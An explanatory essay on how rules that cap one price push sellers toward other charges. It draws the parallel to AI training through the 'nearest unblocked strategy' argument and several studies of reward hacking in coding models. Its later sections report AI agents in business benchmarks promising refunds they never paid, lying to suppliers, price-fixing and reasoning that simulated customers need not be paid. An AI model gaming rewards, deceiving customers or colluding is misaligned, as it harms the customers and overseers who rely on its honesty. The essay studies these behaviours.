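Merchants have long argued that the Federal Reserve set its cap on debit card fees too high. Corner Post, a truck stop in North Dakota, challenged the rule, arguing that the law lets banks recover only the costs of processing payments. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit had upheld the rule in an earlier case, but in August 2025 a district judge in North Dakota sided with Corner Post. The judge suspended the decision during the appeal so that debit fees would not become "a completely unregulated market" (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

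On 26 October 2026 three Eighth Circuit judges unanimously agreed that the Federal Reserve must rewrite the rule. They objected that the rule lets the fee cover labour, technology and fraud prevention, and sets one maximum regardless of what a payment costs. According to KFGO's *Appeals court upholds ruling in favor of North Dakota truck stop over* (2026), the decision will not take effect until the board has had a chance to appeal, and the board had not said whether it would. A second challenge was due before the Sixth Circuit in October. *Debit fee battle 'huge looming threat' to large retail banks* (Pizzolato, 2026) names JPMorganChase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo as the banks with the most revenue at risk.

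A pending Federal Reserve proposal would lower the flat part of the cap from 21 to 14.4 cents. A bank would lose about $1.65 a month on a customer who makes 25 debit purchases in that time. If it recovered the same share of the loss as Mukharlyamov and Sarin estimated for the first cap, that customer's account would cost about 70 cents more a month. A cap based only on processing costs could be lower still. The banking associations told the Eighth Circuit that such a cap would fall below most banks' costs and put their members at "significant risk".

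### Proposals to cap card interest at 10%

Credit card interest charges bring in much more than late fees. The CFPB counts $160 billion in card interest charges in 2024, and the average rate on accounts that pay interest was 22.36% in late 2026. President Trump called for a 10% cap to begin on 20 January 2026, but Congress did not act. On 21 November, after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, he said he would work with them on it. Elizabeth Warren, the senator expected to lead the banking committee, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley both support a cap. Bills already before Congress would temporarily cap rates at 10% and make lenders forfeit the interest if they broke the cap.

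Newsday's *Trump vows to work with Democrats to cap credit card interest rates* (2026) cites researchers who estimate that a 10% cap on card interest rates would save Americans about $100 billion a year. They expect the industry to remain profitable but offer less generous rewards. The estimate assumes that people keep their cards and borrow as much as before. On that assumption it is plausible, since cutting the average rate from 22.36% to 10% on 2024 balances would save about $88 billion.

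Others expect lenders to respond more strongly. Mariano Torras, an economist at Adelphi University who calls a ceiling on card rates overdue, calculates that the cap would cut a household's yearly interest on an $8,000 debt from $1,800 to $800. But he says in *Credit card cap* (Higham, 2026) that lenders might raise annual fees, cut rewards, lower credit limits and withdraw from subprime lending, and would "probably" do all of these. The American Bankers Association, which opposed the cap from the start, similarly forecasts closed accounts and less credit for people with low scores or short credit histories.

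The CARD Act gives only limited reason to expect otherwise. A $100 billion reduction would be nearly five times as large, relative to total card debt, as the one Agarwal and colleagues measured. Many borrowers also know their interest rate better than their late fee, and the formula above implies a larger offset when customers notice the price that falls. If a cap counts only interest, an annual fee is an obvious way to replace the lost revenue.

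How many people would lose their cards under a 10% rate cap depends on how much of today's interest covers losses and how much is profit. Suppose a lender pays 4% for its funds and 3% to run its accounts (invented numbers). At a rate of 22%, it can serve any group of borrowers whose unpaid debts cost it less than 15% of balances a year. At 10%, it can serve only groups that cost it less than 3%. A group that costs 6% would need to pay fees worth another 3% of what it owes. For a household with an $8,000 balance, that is $240 a year, but it would still pay $720 less in total than it does at 22%. These borrowers would lose their cards if the lender couldn't charge the fee or chose not to serve them.

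Torras warns that people in that position may turn to payday loans, some of which charge around 400% a year. A borrower who owes $1,000 on a card would save about $124 a year under the cap, but borrowing $300 at 400% for five weeks would cost nearly as much.

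## The nearest unblocked strategy in AI training

Developers train many AI systems by *reinforcement learning*. The system attempts a task, a program or a person gives the result a score, called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes a system earns a high reward in a way its developers didn't intend, which is known as *reward hacking*. If the developers forbid only that behaviour and leave the reward unchanged, they are in much the same position as a government that caps a headline price, because training still reinforces every other way of getting a high score.

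### Yudkowsky's argument

In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described what tends to happen when developers dislike the strategy, X, that an optimiser ranks first. They add a penalty that they think covers everything wrong with X, and the optimiser ranks its options again. Whatever made X score well is often true of very similar strategies too, so the new top-ranked strategy is likely to be X′, the one most like X that avoids the penalty.

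A bigger penalty on X doesn't help. Suppose X scores 10, a close variant scores 9.5, and the behaviour the developers want scores 4. A penalty of 100 on X moves the optimiser to the variant, which scores half a point less than X did. A penalty of 1,000 has the same effect, because it doesn't apply to the variant. To get the behaviour they want, the developers have to exclude everything else that scores more than 4, or change the scoring so that the wanted behaviour scores highest.

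The optimiser selects the best remaining strategy, whether or not it resembles X. It usually does, because similar strategies usually have similar results. The monopolist in the earlier example preferred a fee to a quality cut for the same reason.

Yudkowsky's own example is an AI system whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with the rubbish. As its developers make it more capable, it finds more options, and it plans to give people heroin. They penalise heroin, and it plans to use cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it starts to research a new one. When they widen the ban to cover drugging people by force, it plans to have a separate machine do it, then to pay people to do it, and then to advertise heroin. The developers penalise that too, and the system goes back to helping with the rubbish. Later, when it has become too capable for anyone to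 change its goal, it finds a way to alter people's brains directly.

Each patch in this story works on the options the system has at the time, but the trouble returns when the system gains new ones. Good behaviour after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch is complete.

The argument applies only if the system searches for whatever achieves its goal and the domain is too complicated for anyone to list all the close alternatives to X. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square is complete, because anyone can check the other eight squares and see that none of them works like the centre. The developers must also be unable to state exactly what they value. Chess has far too many positions to list, but a chess program doesn't need endless patches, because the rules define a win exactly.

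Yudkowsky adds that people often respond to a new law with the closest thing it still allows. DoorDash's "Chicago Fee" and the smaller candy bars of the Second World War fit that description.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that nobody was likely to build a system that maximises a goal minus a list of improvised penalties, because the approach looks "totally doomed". He took the argument as a reason to avoid explicitly defined goals altogether. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives would also end up choosing whichever of many varied options scored highest on some measure. The argument has since proved more relevant than Christiano's reply suggests, because developers train coding models on automatic tests and repair the tests when models exploit them, which is close to the approach he expected people to avoid.

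### Patches as examples of a general rule

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, looked for a solution to this problem. In Armstrong's example, a cleaning robot rushes its work and knocks over a white vase. Its owners add a rule against breaking white vases, and the robot breaks a blue one. They add a rule about blue vases, then red ones, and so on. The problem is the same whether a patch constrains what the robot may do or changes its reward.

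Armstrong proposed that the robot should treat the patches as examples and work out the general rule behind them, in this case not to break vases. He left open how far such learning can reach, for example whether a system given rules against vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people could infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. He also worried that a system might instead learn to manipulate the people who write the patches.

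Readers of the post disagreed about how well this would work. One argued that neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their examples, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another answered that this helps only when the rule the developers want is the simpler one. If people give rewards by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be simpler than whatever they meant to reward. Armstrong later commented that the post was old and no longer really matched Armstrong's views, but didn't say which parts.

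Lawmakers face a similar choice between listing cases and stating a principle. A hotel can get around a rule against "resort fees" by renaming the fee, but the FTC's general test for mandatory charges covers the fee under any name.

### When a fix holds

A patch can succeed by correcting the objective, so that the unwanted behaviour no longer scores well, or by leaving the optimiser no nearby high-scoring strategy to switch to. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, many from the researchers who saw it happen. Three of them show how much a patch's success depends on the strategies that remain available.

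| System | Unwanted strategy | Fix | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams playing hide-and-seek in a simulated world | Hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever | Boundaries, and a penalty for leaving the play area | Inventive play of the kind researchers wanted, then exploits of bugs in the simulated physics |
| A program playing the video game *Pokémon Red* | It watched moving water and flowers, which earned a reward for new sights | A higher threshold for what counted as new | It explored the rest of the map |
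| A controller for the hot gas in a fusion reactor | It used magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which strained the machine | Researchers took those coils out of its control | After retraining, it controlled the gas without the strain |

The *Pokémon* fix corrected the reward. The fusion fix removed one of a few options, and the other coils could still perform the task. The boundaries in hide-and-seek stopped the agents from running away, but the simulated physics contained other bugs that nobody had listed.

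Dharna and colleagues also describe software agents in the strategy game *StarCraft II* that earned points by letting enemy units recover their shields and then attacking them again. They say that after a patch, the agents learned to leave the area in which they had control, so that the game's own AI took over and fought for them. But one of the researchers involved says this second exploit came from early experiments with a different reward, so the patch may not have caused it. The collection also can't show how often patches fail, because it gathers surprising stories and is less likely to include a patch that worked.

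*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often language models that use tools exploit flaws in how their tasks are set up. Securing the environment against these exploits cut their rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. The models therefore rarely switched to other exploits. They could already complete most tasks without exploits, so they had less to gain from finding new ones than a system that scores poorly without them. The benchmark also tests finished models, which can't learn from thousands of failed attempts as a model in training can.

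### Objectives that leave something out

Correcting the objective is the more thorough fix, but developers can rarely write down everything they care about. Economists have found that contracts routinely leave things out too, because covering every case is impossible or too expensive, some terms would cost too much to enforce, or the parties plan to renegotiate once they know more. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued that rewards are incomplete for similar reasons, and that developers should plan for the omissions instead of treating them as design errors.

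Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyzed how much harm such a gap can do. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but gives a robot an objective that mentions only *J* < *L* of them. The model represents limited resources by requiring C(s) ≤ 0 for every possible state of the world *s*, where C increases with each attribute. Once the robot reaches this limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

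Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The system's objective counts only revenue and engagement.

In an invented example, revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the two attributes it counts, the total rises until all four stand at 5 and the sum is 20. A designer who checked at that point would see a clear improvement. The total then falls and, if no attribute can go below zero, ends at 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero.

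Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes, so the state would not be final.

Their main theorem concerns the size of the loss. Name any level of total value, however low. An objective that omits even one attribute will eventually bring the total down to that level or below it, provided that two conditions hold:

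- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the example above, the floor at zero limits the damage.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. In mathematical terms, the set of possible states worth at least *u* is compact for every *u*. This holds, for instance, when each attribute contributes separately to value and to resource use, and further gains in it bring less and less value for the resources they take.

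A seller under a price cap only partly fits this model. Profit depends partly on quality, so the monopolist in the earlier example didn't cut quality to the minimum. An omitted attribute falls that far only when no part of the objective depends on it.

One remedy in the model is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute at its starting level. With a suitable objective, any increase in the objective is then a real gain for the person, but the robot would have to protect things its designers never listed. Another remedy is for the person to replace the objective at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks. It isn't guaranteed to work if the robot might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, and the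 best response to the worst case is to switch the robot off at once.

NeurIPS's summary of the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was positive overall but recorded doubts about how far the results apply to current systems and how transparent their conditions are. The paper's theorem describes unlimited optimisation, whereas real systems stop training, face competitors and have people watching them, so we can't use the theorem to predict how far an omitted attribute will fall in practice.

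### Closing two loopholes out of three

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tested what a model does when developers close some loopholes and leave another open. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open programming model that is small by current standards at 14 billion parameters, on competition problems. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed, but the tests were incomplete and had three loopholes that each let a program pass without solving the problem. A complete set of tests, not used in this training, showed whether the programs worked. The researchers counted a program as an exploit if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and below 10% on the complete ones.

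Training on the flawed reward improved real performance at first. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100, then fell to 12% as exploits became more common. Exploits reached a sustained 25% of solutions at about step 164 and levelled off near 65%.

At about step 180, when 40% of solutions were exploits, the researchers copied the model several times and trained each copy further under a different reward, without telling the model. For three of the copies, they closed two loopholes and left a different one open in each. Sixty steps later, the open loophole accounted for 85 to 91% of each copy's exploits and appeared in 49 to 61% of all its solutions. Total exploitation in these copies must therefore have been between about 54% and 72%, compared with about 65% when all three loopholes stayed open, so closing two reduced exploitation only a little, if at all.

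The researchers trained another copy on the complete tests instead. Exploits fell from 40% of solutions to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, and more of the programs really worked. After 80 steps, they brought back the flawed reward. Exploits rose back to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

A separate measurement suggests why they returned so fast. Throughout training, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of exploits and asked whether each program solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how. The model gave strong answers to all three questions for about 73% of the exploits, and that share hardly changed while it trained on the correct reward. It had mostly stopped using the loopholes but could still explain them. In the three branches with one loophole open, the model got better at explaining that loophole 12 to 17 steps before it started using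 it more, which could give developers some warning.

Only a random reward brought the share down, to about 15%. That is hardly a remedy, since a random reward doesn't teach programming either.

The comparison between 22 and 164 steps probably overstates the effect of remembered loopholes. The 22-step run started from a model that had already practiced these problems for about 260 steps, while the 164-step run started from one with no practice on them. A better comparison would use a model that had trained just as long on the correct reward and had never encountered the loopholes. Still, the steady 73% makes remembered loopholes a more likely explanation than practice alone.

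The experiment covers only coding tasks with automatic tests, and the researchers knew all three loopholes in advance. The model had also encountered them before, so it only had to switch between tricks it could already use, not discover a new one. Unlike AI agents that run simulated businesses, it did not set prices or deal with customers. The results support the idea that optimisation moves to whatever still earns reward, but they don't measure how much revenue a pricing agent would shift.

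### A hundred rounds of patches

A model can also keep finding loopholes that nobody has shown it. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations with loopholes that institutions later tried to close. In each, a language model wrote plans for someone subject to the rules, and a second model worked out what the plans would achieve and scored them. The instructions asked for a high score and did not mention loopholes. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it and training continued.

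Within ten rounds, the model had rediscovered loopholes matching 61% of the historical fixes. The same model reached only 43% when given a growing list of patches but no training. Training therefore added to what the model would have written anyway.

Liu and colleagues extended five of the simulations to 100 rounds, and loopholes kept accumulating. They counted 65 under airline ticket rules, 32 under credit card rules and 12 under the salary cap of American professional basketball. But the best scores in the airline and credit card settings came in the first two rounds, as we should expect if an optimiser loses its best options and turns to worse ones. In four of the five settings, none of the plans in the final round got past the accumulated rules. This is weak evidence that the patches were starting to work, because a single round contains only a few plans.

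Larger penalties made little difference. Liu and colleagues made the model lose up to 20 times as many points for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, but this mostly delayed the first discovery. The likely reason, as in Yudkowsky's argument, is that a plan that avoids the listed outcomes avoids the penalty too, whatever its size.

The loopholes also kept coming because many of the patches were narrow. A language model wrote the patches, and they often blocked the visible form of an exploit without changing its mechanism, as with the rules about white and blue vases. Broader patches might have ended the search for loopholes sooner.

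*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) uses the same sequence to repair tests. One AI agent tries to cheat a test, a second closes the loophole, and a third checks that an honest solution still passes. Many tasks had several distinct exploits, and new ones appeared after one was blocked. The first agent was told to cheat, so the results show how many loopholes a test can contain, but not how often a model would look for them unasked.

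Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measure of economic damage. Their simulator simplifies how institutions work, and a language model judged which loopholes matched the historical ones, though it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 cases. In the airline simulation, the model plays a traveller looking for a cheap fare, so the results show how a buyer might get around a seller's rules, not how an airline would respond to a cap.

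## AI agents that run simulated businesses

An AI agent that runs a shop can change its fees, refunds, stock and service as well as its prices, so it resembles a regulated seller more closely than a coding model does. No published experiment appears to have capped such an agent's headline price and measured the effect on fees, quality and supply. The closest test instead makes a fee hard to collect and leaves the price uncapped.

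### When buyers can avoid a fee

*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulates a car rental market in which language models play 200 renters and six sellers. A rental costs sellers $80 a day to provide, but they advertise about $70 and make up the difference with two fees. One is a refuelling charge of up to $15 for returning the car with too little fuel, which the renter can avoid only by driving to a pump. The other is a charge of up to $12 for a pre-ticked add-on, which the renter can cancel online, but only before a deadline stated deep in the contract.

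In each period, a seller sees its accounts and advice from a pricing tool, which uses that seller's own sales to work out the most profitable daily rate and fees. The seller then sets both fees and picks a daily rate within 10% of the one the tool recommends. It also decides where to show each fee (on the listing, in a numbered clause or in an appendix) and whether to obstruct cancellation, for example by accepting it only by phone. A seller that shows both fees on the listing and doesn't obstruct cancellation can display a transparency badge.

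After eight periods, Huang and Xiao gave half the renters an AI assistant that could cancel the add-on for them. They ran each market forward from that point several times, varying whether renters had assistants and whether sellers could change their terms. Comparing these runs separates the effect of the assistants from the effect of the sellers' response.

The assistants cut their users' spending by $13.70 a day when sellers had to keep their terms, but by only $8.70 when sellers could adapt. About $5.00 of the $8.70 came from lower bills. The other $3.70 came from renters who would otherwise have failed to book a car and paid $120 for taxis.

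The assistants cost sellers $4.34 in fee revenue per rental, and sellers that could adapt recovered about 55% of it. They did so by raising the daily rate by $4.40, which brought in 120% of the lost revenue, but they also cut their fees, which gave back 65%. Revenue therefore moved from fees to the headline price, the opposite of what happens under a price cap.

Renters without assistants paid less in fees but a higher rate. The share of their rentals in which sellers billed for the add-on fell by 30 percentage points, and their total spending rose by 38 cents a day, too little to distinguish from zero. A version of the market with simple programmed agents had predicted an increase of $3.60.

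The 55% averages two very different sets of results. Huang and Xiao planned ten markets and later added twenty. Sellers in the added markets recovered 33% on average, with a margin of error that includes zero, so sellers in the first ten must have recovered nearly everything. All five warnings about whether the markets were viable also came from the first ten. In their limitations section, Huang and Xiao describe the added markets as still running, although their results include them.

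They also compare their figure with a two-thirds shift from fees to prices that they say followed real fee regulation, citing the CARD Act study by Agarwal and colleagues. That study found no evidence of an offset, so it can't serve as the benchmark.

### Letting the pricing tool set the fees

In six of the markets, Huang and Xiao let the pricing tool set the fees and told the sellers about the change. The language models still controlled disclosure, obstruction and, within limits, the daily rate. After assistants arrived, sellers charged no fees 19% of the time when the models set them and 89% of the time when the tool did.

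The tool bases its recommendations on what customers have paid, so it stops recommending a charge when too many of them avoid it. Before the announcement, the language models were slower to drop the fees and used the tool's recommended fees in only about a quarter of their choices. Afterward, they proposed the tool's recommended fees 99% of the time.

With few fees left to avoid, renters with an assistant saved $5.10 a day over the 24 periods instead of $10.40. They spent $3.80 a day more than assisted renters had when the language models set the fees. Six markets are too few to show whether renters without assistants gained or lost.

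Changing the language model that played the sellers had a similar effect. With the same renters and assistants, a second model charged no fees 87% of the time and never obstructed cancellation. The model playing the seller may therefore matter as much as which charge becomes hard to collect in determining how much revenue moves and where it goes.

The results also depend on how much the buyers read. These simulated renters read the contract terms on 82.5% of days, while field studies find that between 0.1% and 1% of human shoppers open a licence agreement. Because the renters read so much, they rewarded openness, treating the transparency badge as worth about $6.50. That probably explains why sellers rarely used their most effective defence, which was to accept cancellations only by phone. Doing so cut the share of assisted renters who cancelled in time from 97% to 13%, yet on average fewer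 than one seller in six obstructed cancellation at all. When Huang and Xiao replaced the renters with programmed ones that did not read the terms, half the sellers obstructed cancellation. Human customers read more like the programmed renters, so real sellers might try harder to keep a fee than the simulated sellers did.

A price cap would be easy to add to this market. If a law capped the daily rate at $70, a seller would need at least $10 in fees from the average rental to cover its costs. It could no longer respond to the assistants by raising the rate, so it would have to charge more for refuelling, obstruct cancellation or lose money. The sellers in the simulation can't offer worse cars or fewer of them, so a full test of the cap would also need those options.

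### A company under changing labour laws

*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates a company that faces new laws. The company employs three workers in an isolated town and aims to maximise profit and capital. The workers start on 30 an hour for a 40-hour week, and the company spends 500 a month on safety. A welfare score combines each worker's cash, hours and hourly wage with the company's safety spending. One language model, DeepSeek-Chat, plays every role, including the judges and the legislature.

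Each party acts twice a month for four months. Workers can negotiate, sue, strike or damage property. The courts can punish only what a law forbids, but the legislature periodically reviews the workers' cases and can write new laws to cover them.

With no laws in place, the company cut wages and safety spending. When a new law made one of these strategies costly, the company switched to another that no law covered yet. Wang and colleagues call this a "cat-and-mouse" dynamic. They base their description on the simulation records and don't count how often the company switched or how much money each switch recovered.

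The welfare scores measure the combined result. Over six runs of each setting, workers' scores averaged 58.75 with no law and 67.52 when the legislature could respond, and varied by 11.8 and 7.2 points respectively. If those last two figures are standard deviations across the six runs, the gap of nearly 9 points between the averages is about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could have produced it.

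Taken at face value, the scores suggest that closing loopholes helped even though the company kept looking for new ones. Welfare settled at a higher level once the legislature dealt with the most common forms of exploitation. Workers did better still, averaging 74.72, when the setting began with basic labour protections. The average fell to 69.63 when filing a lawsuit also required them to pay fees and counted as absence from work.

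The simulation overstates how quickly lawmakers respond, because its legislature began closing loopholes in the second month and real legislatures take far longer. It also models a small town with one employer, and the company was instructed to maximise profit, which gave it little reason to pursue other goals.

### Refunds in Vending-Bench

An owner's instructions to an agent may not cover how to treat a customer who received a faulty product. The company Andon Labs tests what agents do in such cases, among other things, by having language models run a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. A model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked.

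Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* reproduces the model's instructions, under which only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. Customers sometimes write to demand refunds. Paying a refund lowers the balance and seems to earn nothing in return, since Andon Labs mentions the day of the week, season, weather and price as drivers of sales, but not how the owner treated earlier customers.

A model that pursued only the stated goal would refuse every refund. Several models refused nearly all of them, but at least one did the opposite.

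| Model | What it did about refunds | Average balance after a year alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Promised a refund and did not pay it | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Paid none | $10,937 |
| GPT-5.5 | Paid all | $7,524 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Ignored complaints that deserved one | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused them | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.7 | Refused most | $10,537 |

In games where several models ran machines at the same location, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each received hundreds of requests for refunds on faulty items. GPT-5.5 paid all of them and still made more money than Opus 4.7, which paid none.

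Opus 4.6 offered a customer $3.50 and then decided not to send it, according to Inc. The technology site TechFeed reports that Opus 5 made no false promises of that kind but left valid complaints unanswered.

In the solo runs, every model in the table that withheld refunds finished ahead of GPT-5.5, but withholding refunds can explain only part of their lead. If a year brings 300 requests at $3.50 each (the number of requests is invented), paying them all costs $1,050, less than a third of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The rest must come from buying, pricing and stocking. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's balance. A model therefore has far more to gain from running the business better than from withholding refunds.

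Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 showed no sign of the deception seen in earlier Claude models, including lies about refunds, and earned much less. These results do not show that honesty reduced its earnings, because Opus 4.8 also made mistakes unrelated to treating customers fairly. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, accepted prices about twice as high from suppliers, and often left its machine mostly empty.

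Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance, $15,515, and never lied. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428, but it lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 refused refunds and earned less than either GPT-6 model.

Opus 5.5 also shows that a model can drop one kind of misconduct and keep others. Opus 5 had proposed or joined price-fixing deals in all six of its games against other models, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and never took part. It still refused refunds and invented price histories to use against suppliers. Training that discouraged only collusion would produce this pattern, but so would other changes between the two models. Opus 5.5 earned about $1,900 less than Opus 5, so there is no sign that it recovered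 the lost income in other ways.

Vending-Bench has no price cap, so it can't directly show a cap moving revenue elsewhere. It does test a result that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved for unlimited optimisation, that anything missing from the objective falls to its lowest level. Opus 4.7's refunds fell to zero, but GPT-5.5's did not, presumably because its training gave it habits that the instruction to maximise a bank balance did not override. The written goal therefore doesn't reliably predict how an agent will treat what the goal leaves out, so a company would have to observe the particular model.

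An AI agent's behavior in a simulated business may not show how it would behave in a real one. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. A model that reasons this way might pay real customers. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs responds, according to TechFeed, that nobody has established whether models can reliably tell a test from a real business.

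### A rule on margins in a real shop

One experiment with real customers set a floor on prices rather than a cap. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had an AI agent called Claudius run a shop. Claudius handed out discounts indiscriminately and gave too many items away. The experimenters then added a second agent, Seymour, as its chief executive. Seymour had to approve every financial decision, and prices had to leave a margin of at least 50%.

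The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but Seymour tripled the number of refunds. It turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers, but approved about eight times as many.

This resembles displacement, except that the agents were giving money away instead of collecting it. A rule on margins made it harder for them to give money away through low prices, and they shifted some of it to refunds, which the rule did not cover. The figures count transactions, not dollars, so they don't show how much of the saving the refunds cancelled. Seymour's arrival also changed several things at once, and the shop had no comparison group.

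Andon Labs has since made refunds an explicit rule in a test with real money. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that three newer models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, under rules that required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, but it made no sales, so the refund rule never applied to its businesses.

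### Fines in Business Arena

An agent has a stronger reason to follow a rule when breaking it costs money. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models as managers of an export business that buys from suppliers and sells to other companies. The products and supplier offers come from real listings on Alibaba.com, whose owner employs most of the researchers. Each model starts with $80,000. It must obtain a country's required approvals before selling there, and it pays a fine if it trades without them.

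The table gives averages over ten runs for six of the models. The best performer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, finished with $188,488, and the worst, MiniMax M2.5, with $20,856.

| Model | Fines per run | Customer inquiries that led to a sale | Margin on orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2,900 | 57% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | under $100 | 64% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5 | $0 | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | $0 | 63% | 45% |
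| Claude Opus 4.8 | $6,200 | 84% | 33% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $51,750 | 73% | 12% |

The stronger models rarely broke the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fines correspond to little more than one violation per run. MiniMax M2.5 broke the rules about 23 times per run. Each violation cost it roughly $2,280, and its fines equalled almost 90% of the money it lost.

These results don't show that the strong models respect rules for their own sake. The arena reliably imposes large fines, so a model that only maximizes profit should obtain the approvals too. MiniMax M2.5 gained nothing by trading illegally, which suggests poor planning rather than a deliberate choice. Fable 5 paid no fines here, but in Vending-Bench, where skipping a payment carried no penalty, it looked for a reason to skip one. A harder test of obedience would include a rule that an agent could profitably break.

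Customer service is closer to such a test, because no rule requires it and it earns little. Pan and colleagues compared programmed strategies that differed only in how they answered buyers, and found that careful replies added about $5,700 to the final balance compared with ignoring inquiries. Sensible pricing added far more, about $108,000 compared with selling close to cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned the most of any model while leaving many inquiries unanswered or incomplete, but Fable 5 also finished among the leading models and gave far better service.

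Some agents also moved costs out of the listed price even though no cap applied. In one run, GPT-5.5 had no cash left by day 19 and about $90,000 tied up in stock. It sold off slow-moving products, stopped advertising and switched to terms under which buyers pay the export freight and tariffs. After a sudden rise in American tariffs, Gemini 3.5 Flash paused sales to the United States, then reopened them on terms that left the tariff risk with the buyer. The resulting order earned $2,136. Business customers generally understand such terms, so this is less deceptive than a fee that appears at checkout. However, an agent facing a cap on the listed price could use the same change to pass on costs without breaking the cap.

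## The cases compared, and rules that cover more dimensions

Sellers that lost revenue to a rule recovered anywhere from almost none to almost all of it. The table compares the main cases and ends with two AI experiments.

| Case | What changed | Where revenue or cost moved | How much | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York rents, 2019 | Tighter limits on rent increases | Repairs | Serious violations up about 21% | Moderate; depends on which buildings are compared |
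| San Francisco rents, 1994 | Rent control for small older buildings | Owner-occupied and rebuilt homes | About 15% fewer renters in those buildings | Strong |
| Argentine groceries, 2007–15 | Agreed prices for listed products | New, more expensive varieties | Revenue not measured | Strong on prices and availability |
| Hungarian food, 2022–23 | Price caps on a few staples | Other food | Some of the loss, possibly most | Weak; farm prices rose too |
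| American delivery apps | Caps on restaurants' commissions | Diners' fees | A quarter to a third at DoorDash, a tenth at Uber Eats | Good on fees, rough on shares |
| Debit cards (Durbin Amendment) | Cap on the fee shops pay | Bank account fees | From two fifths to nearly all | Good, but estimates differ |
| Credit cards (CARD Act) | Limits on penalty fees | No shift found | About zero | Strong, though a small shift is possible |
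| Airbnb in London, 2019 | Fees shown in the first price | Some hosts' nightly rates | Up about 6% at those hosts | Moderate |
| Simulated car rental | Assistants that cancel an add-on | Daily rate | 55%, or 33% in the later markets | Simulation with wide margins of error |
| Coding model in training | Two of three loopholes closed | The third loophole | Nearly all | One small model |

Only the delivery, debit card, credit card and car rental rows give the share of lost revenue that sellers recovered, so we can't tell whether a 21% rise in housing violations is a larger or smaller response than recovering two-fifths of lost card fees.

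### Five possible explanations

If *salience* decides the outcome, sellers should recover more when buyers overlook the substitute charge. The debit card cap fits, since Bank of America dropped a $5 monthly charge after customers protested, while banks kept the higher minimum balances that fewer people noticed. The CARD Act fits too, if borrowers notice interest rates more than late fees. But salience restrains a seller only if buyers can act on what they notice. Tenants under rent control notice a broken boiler at once, but they can't find another flat as cheap, so the landlord loses little by leaving it broken. The simulated rental firms don't fit either, since they moved their revenue into the daily rate, the most visible price they had.

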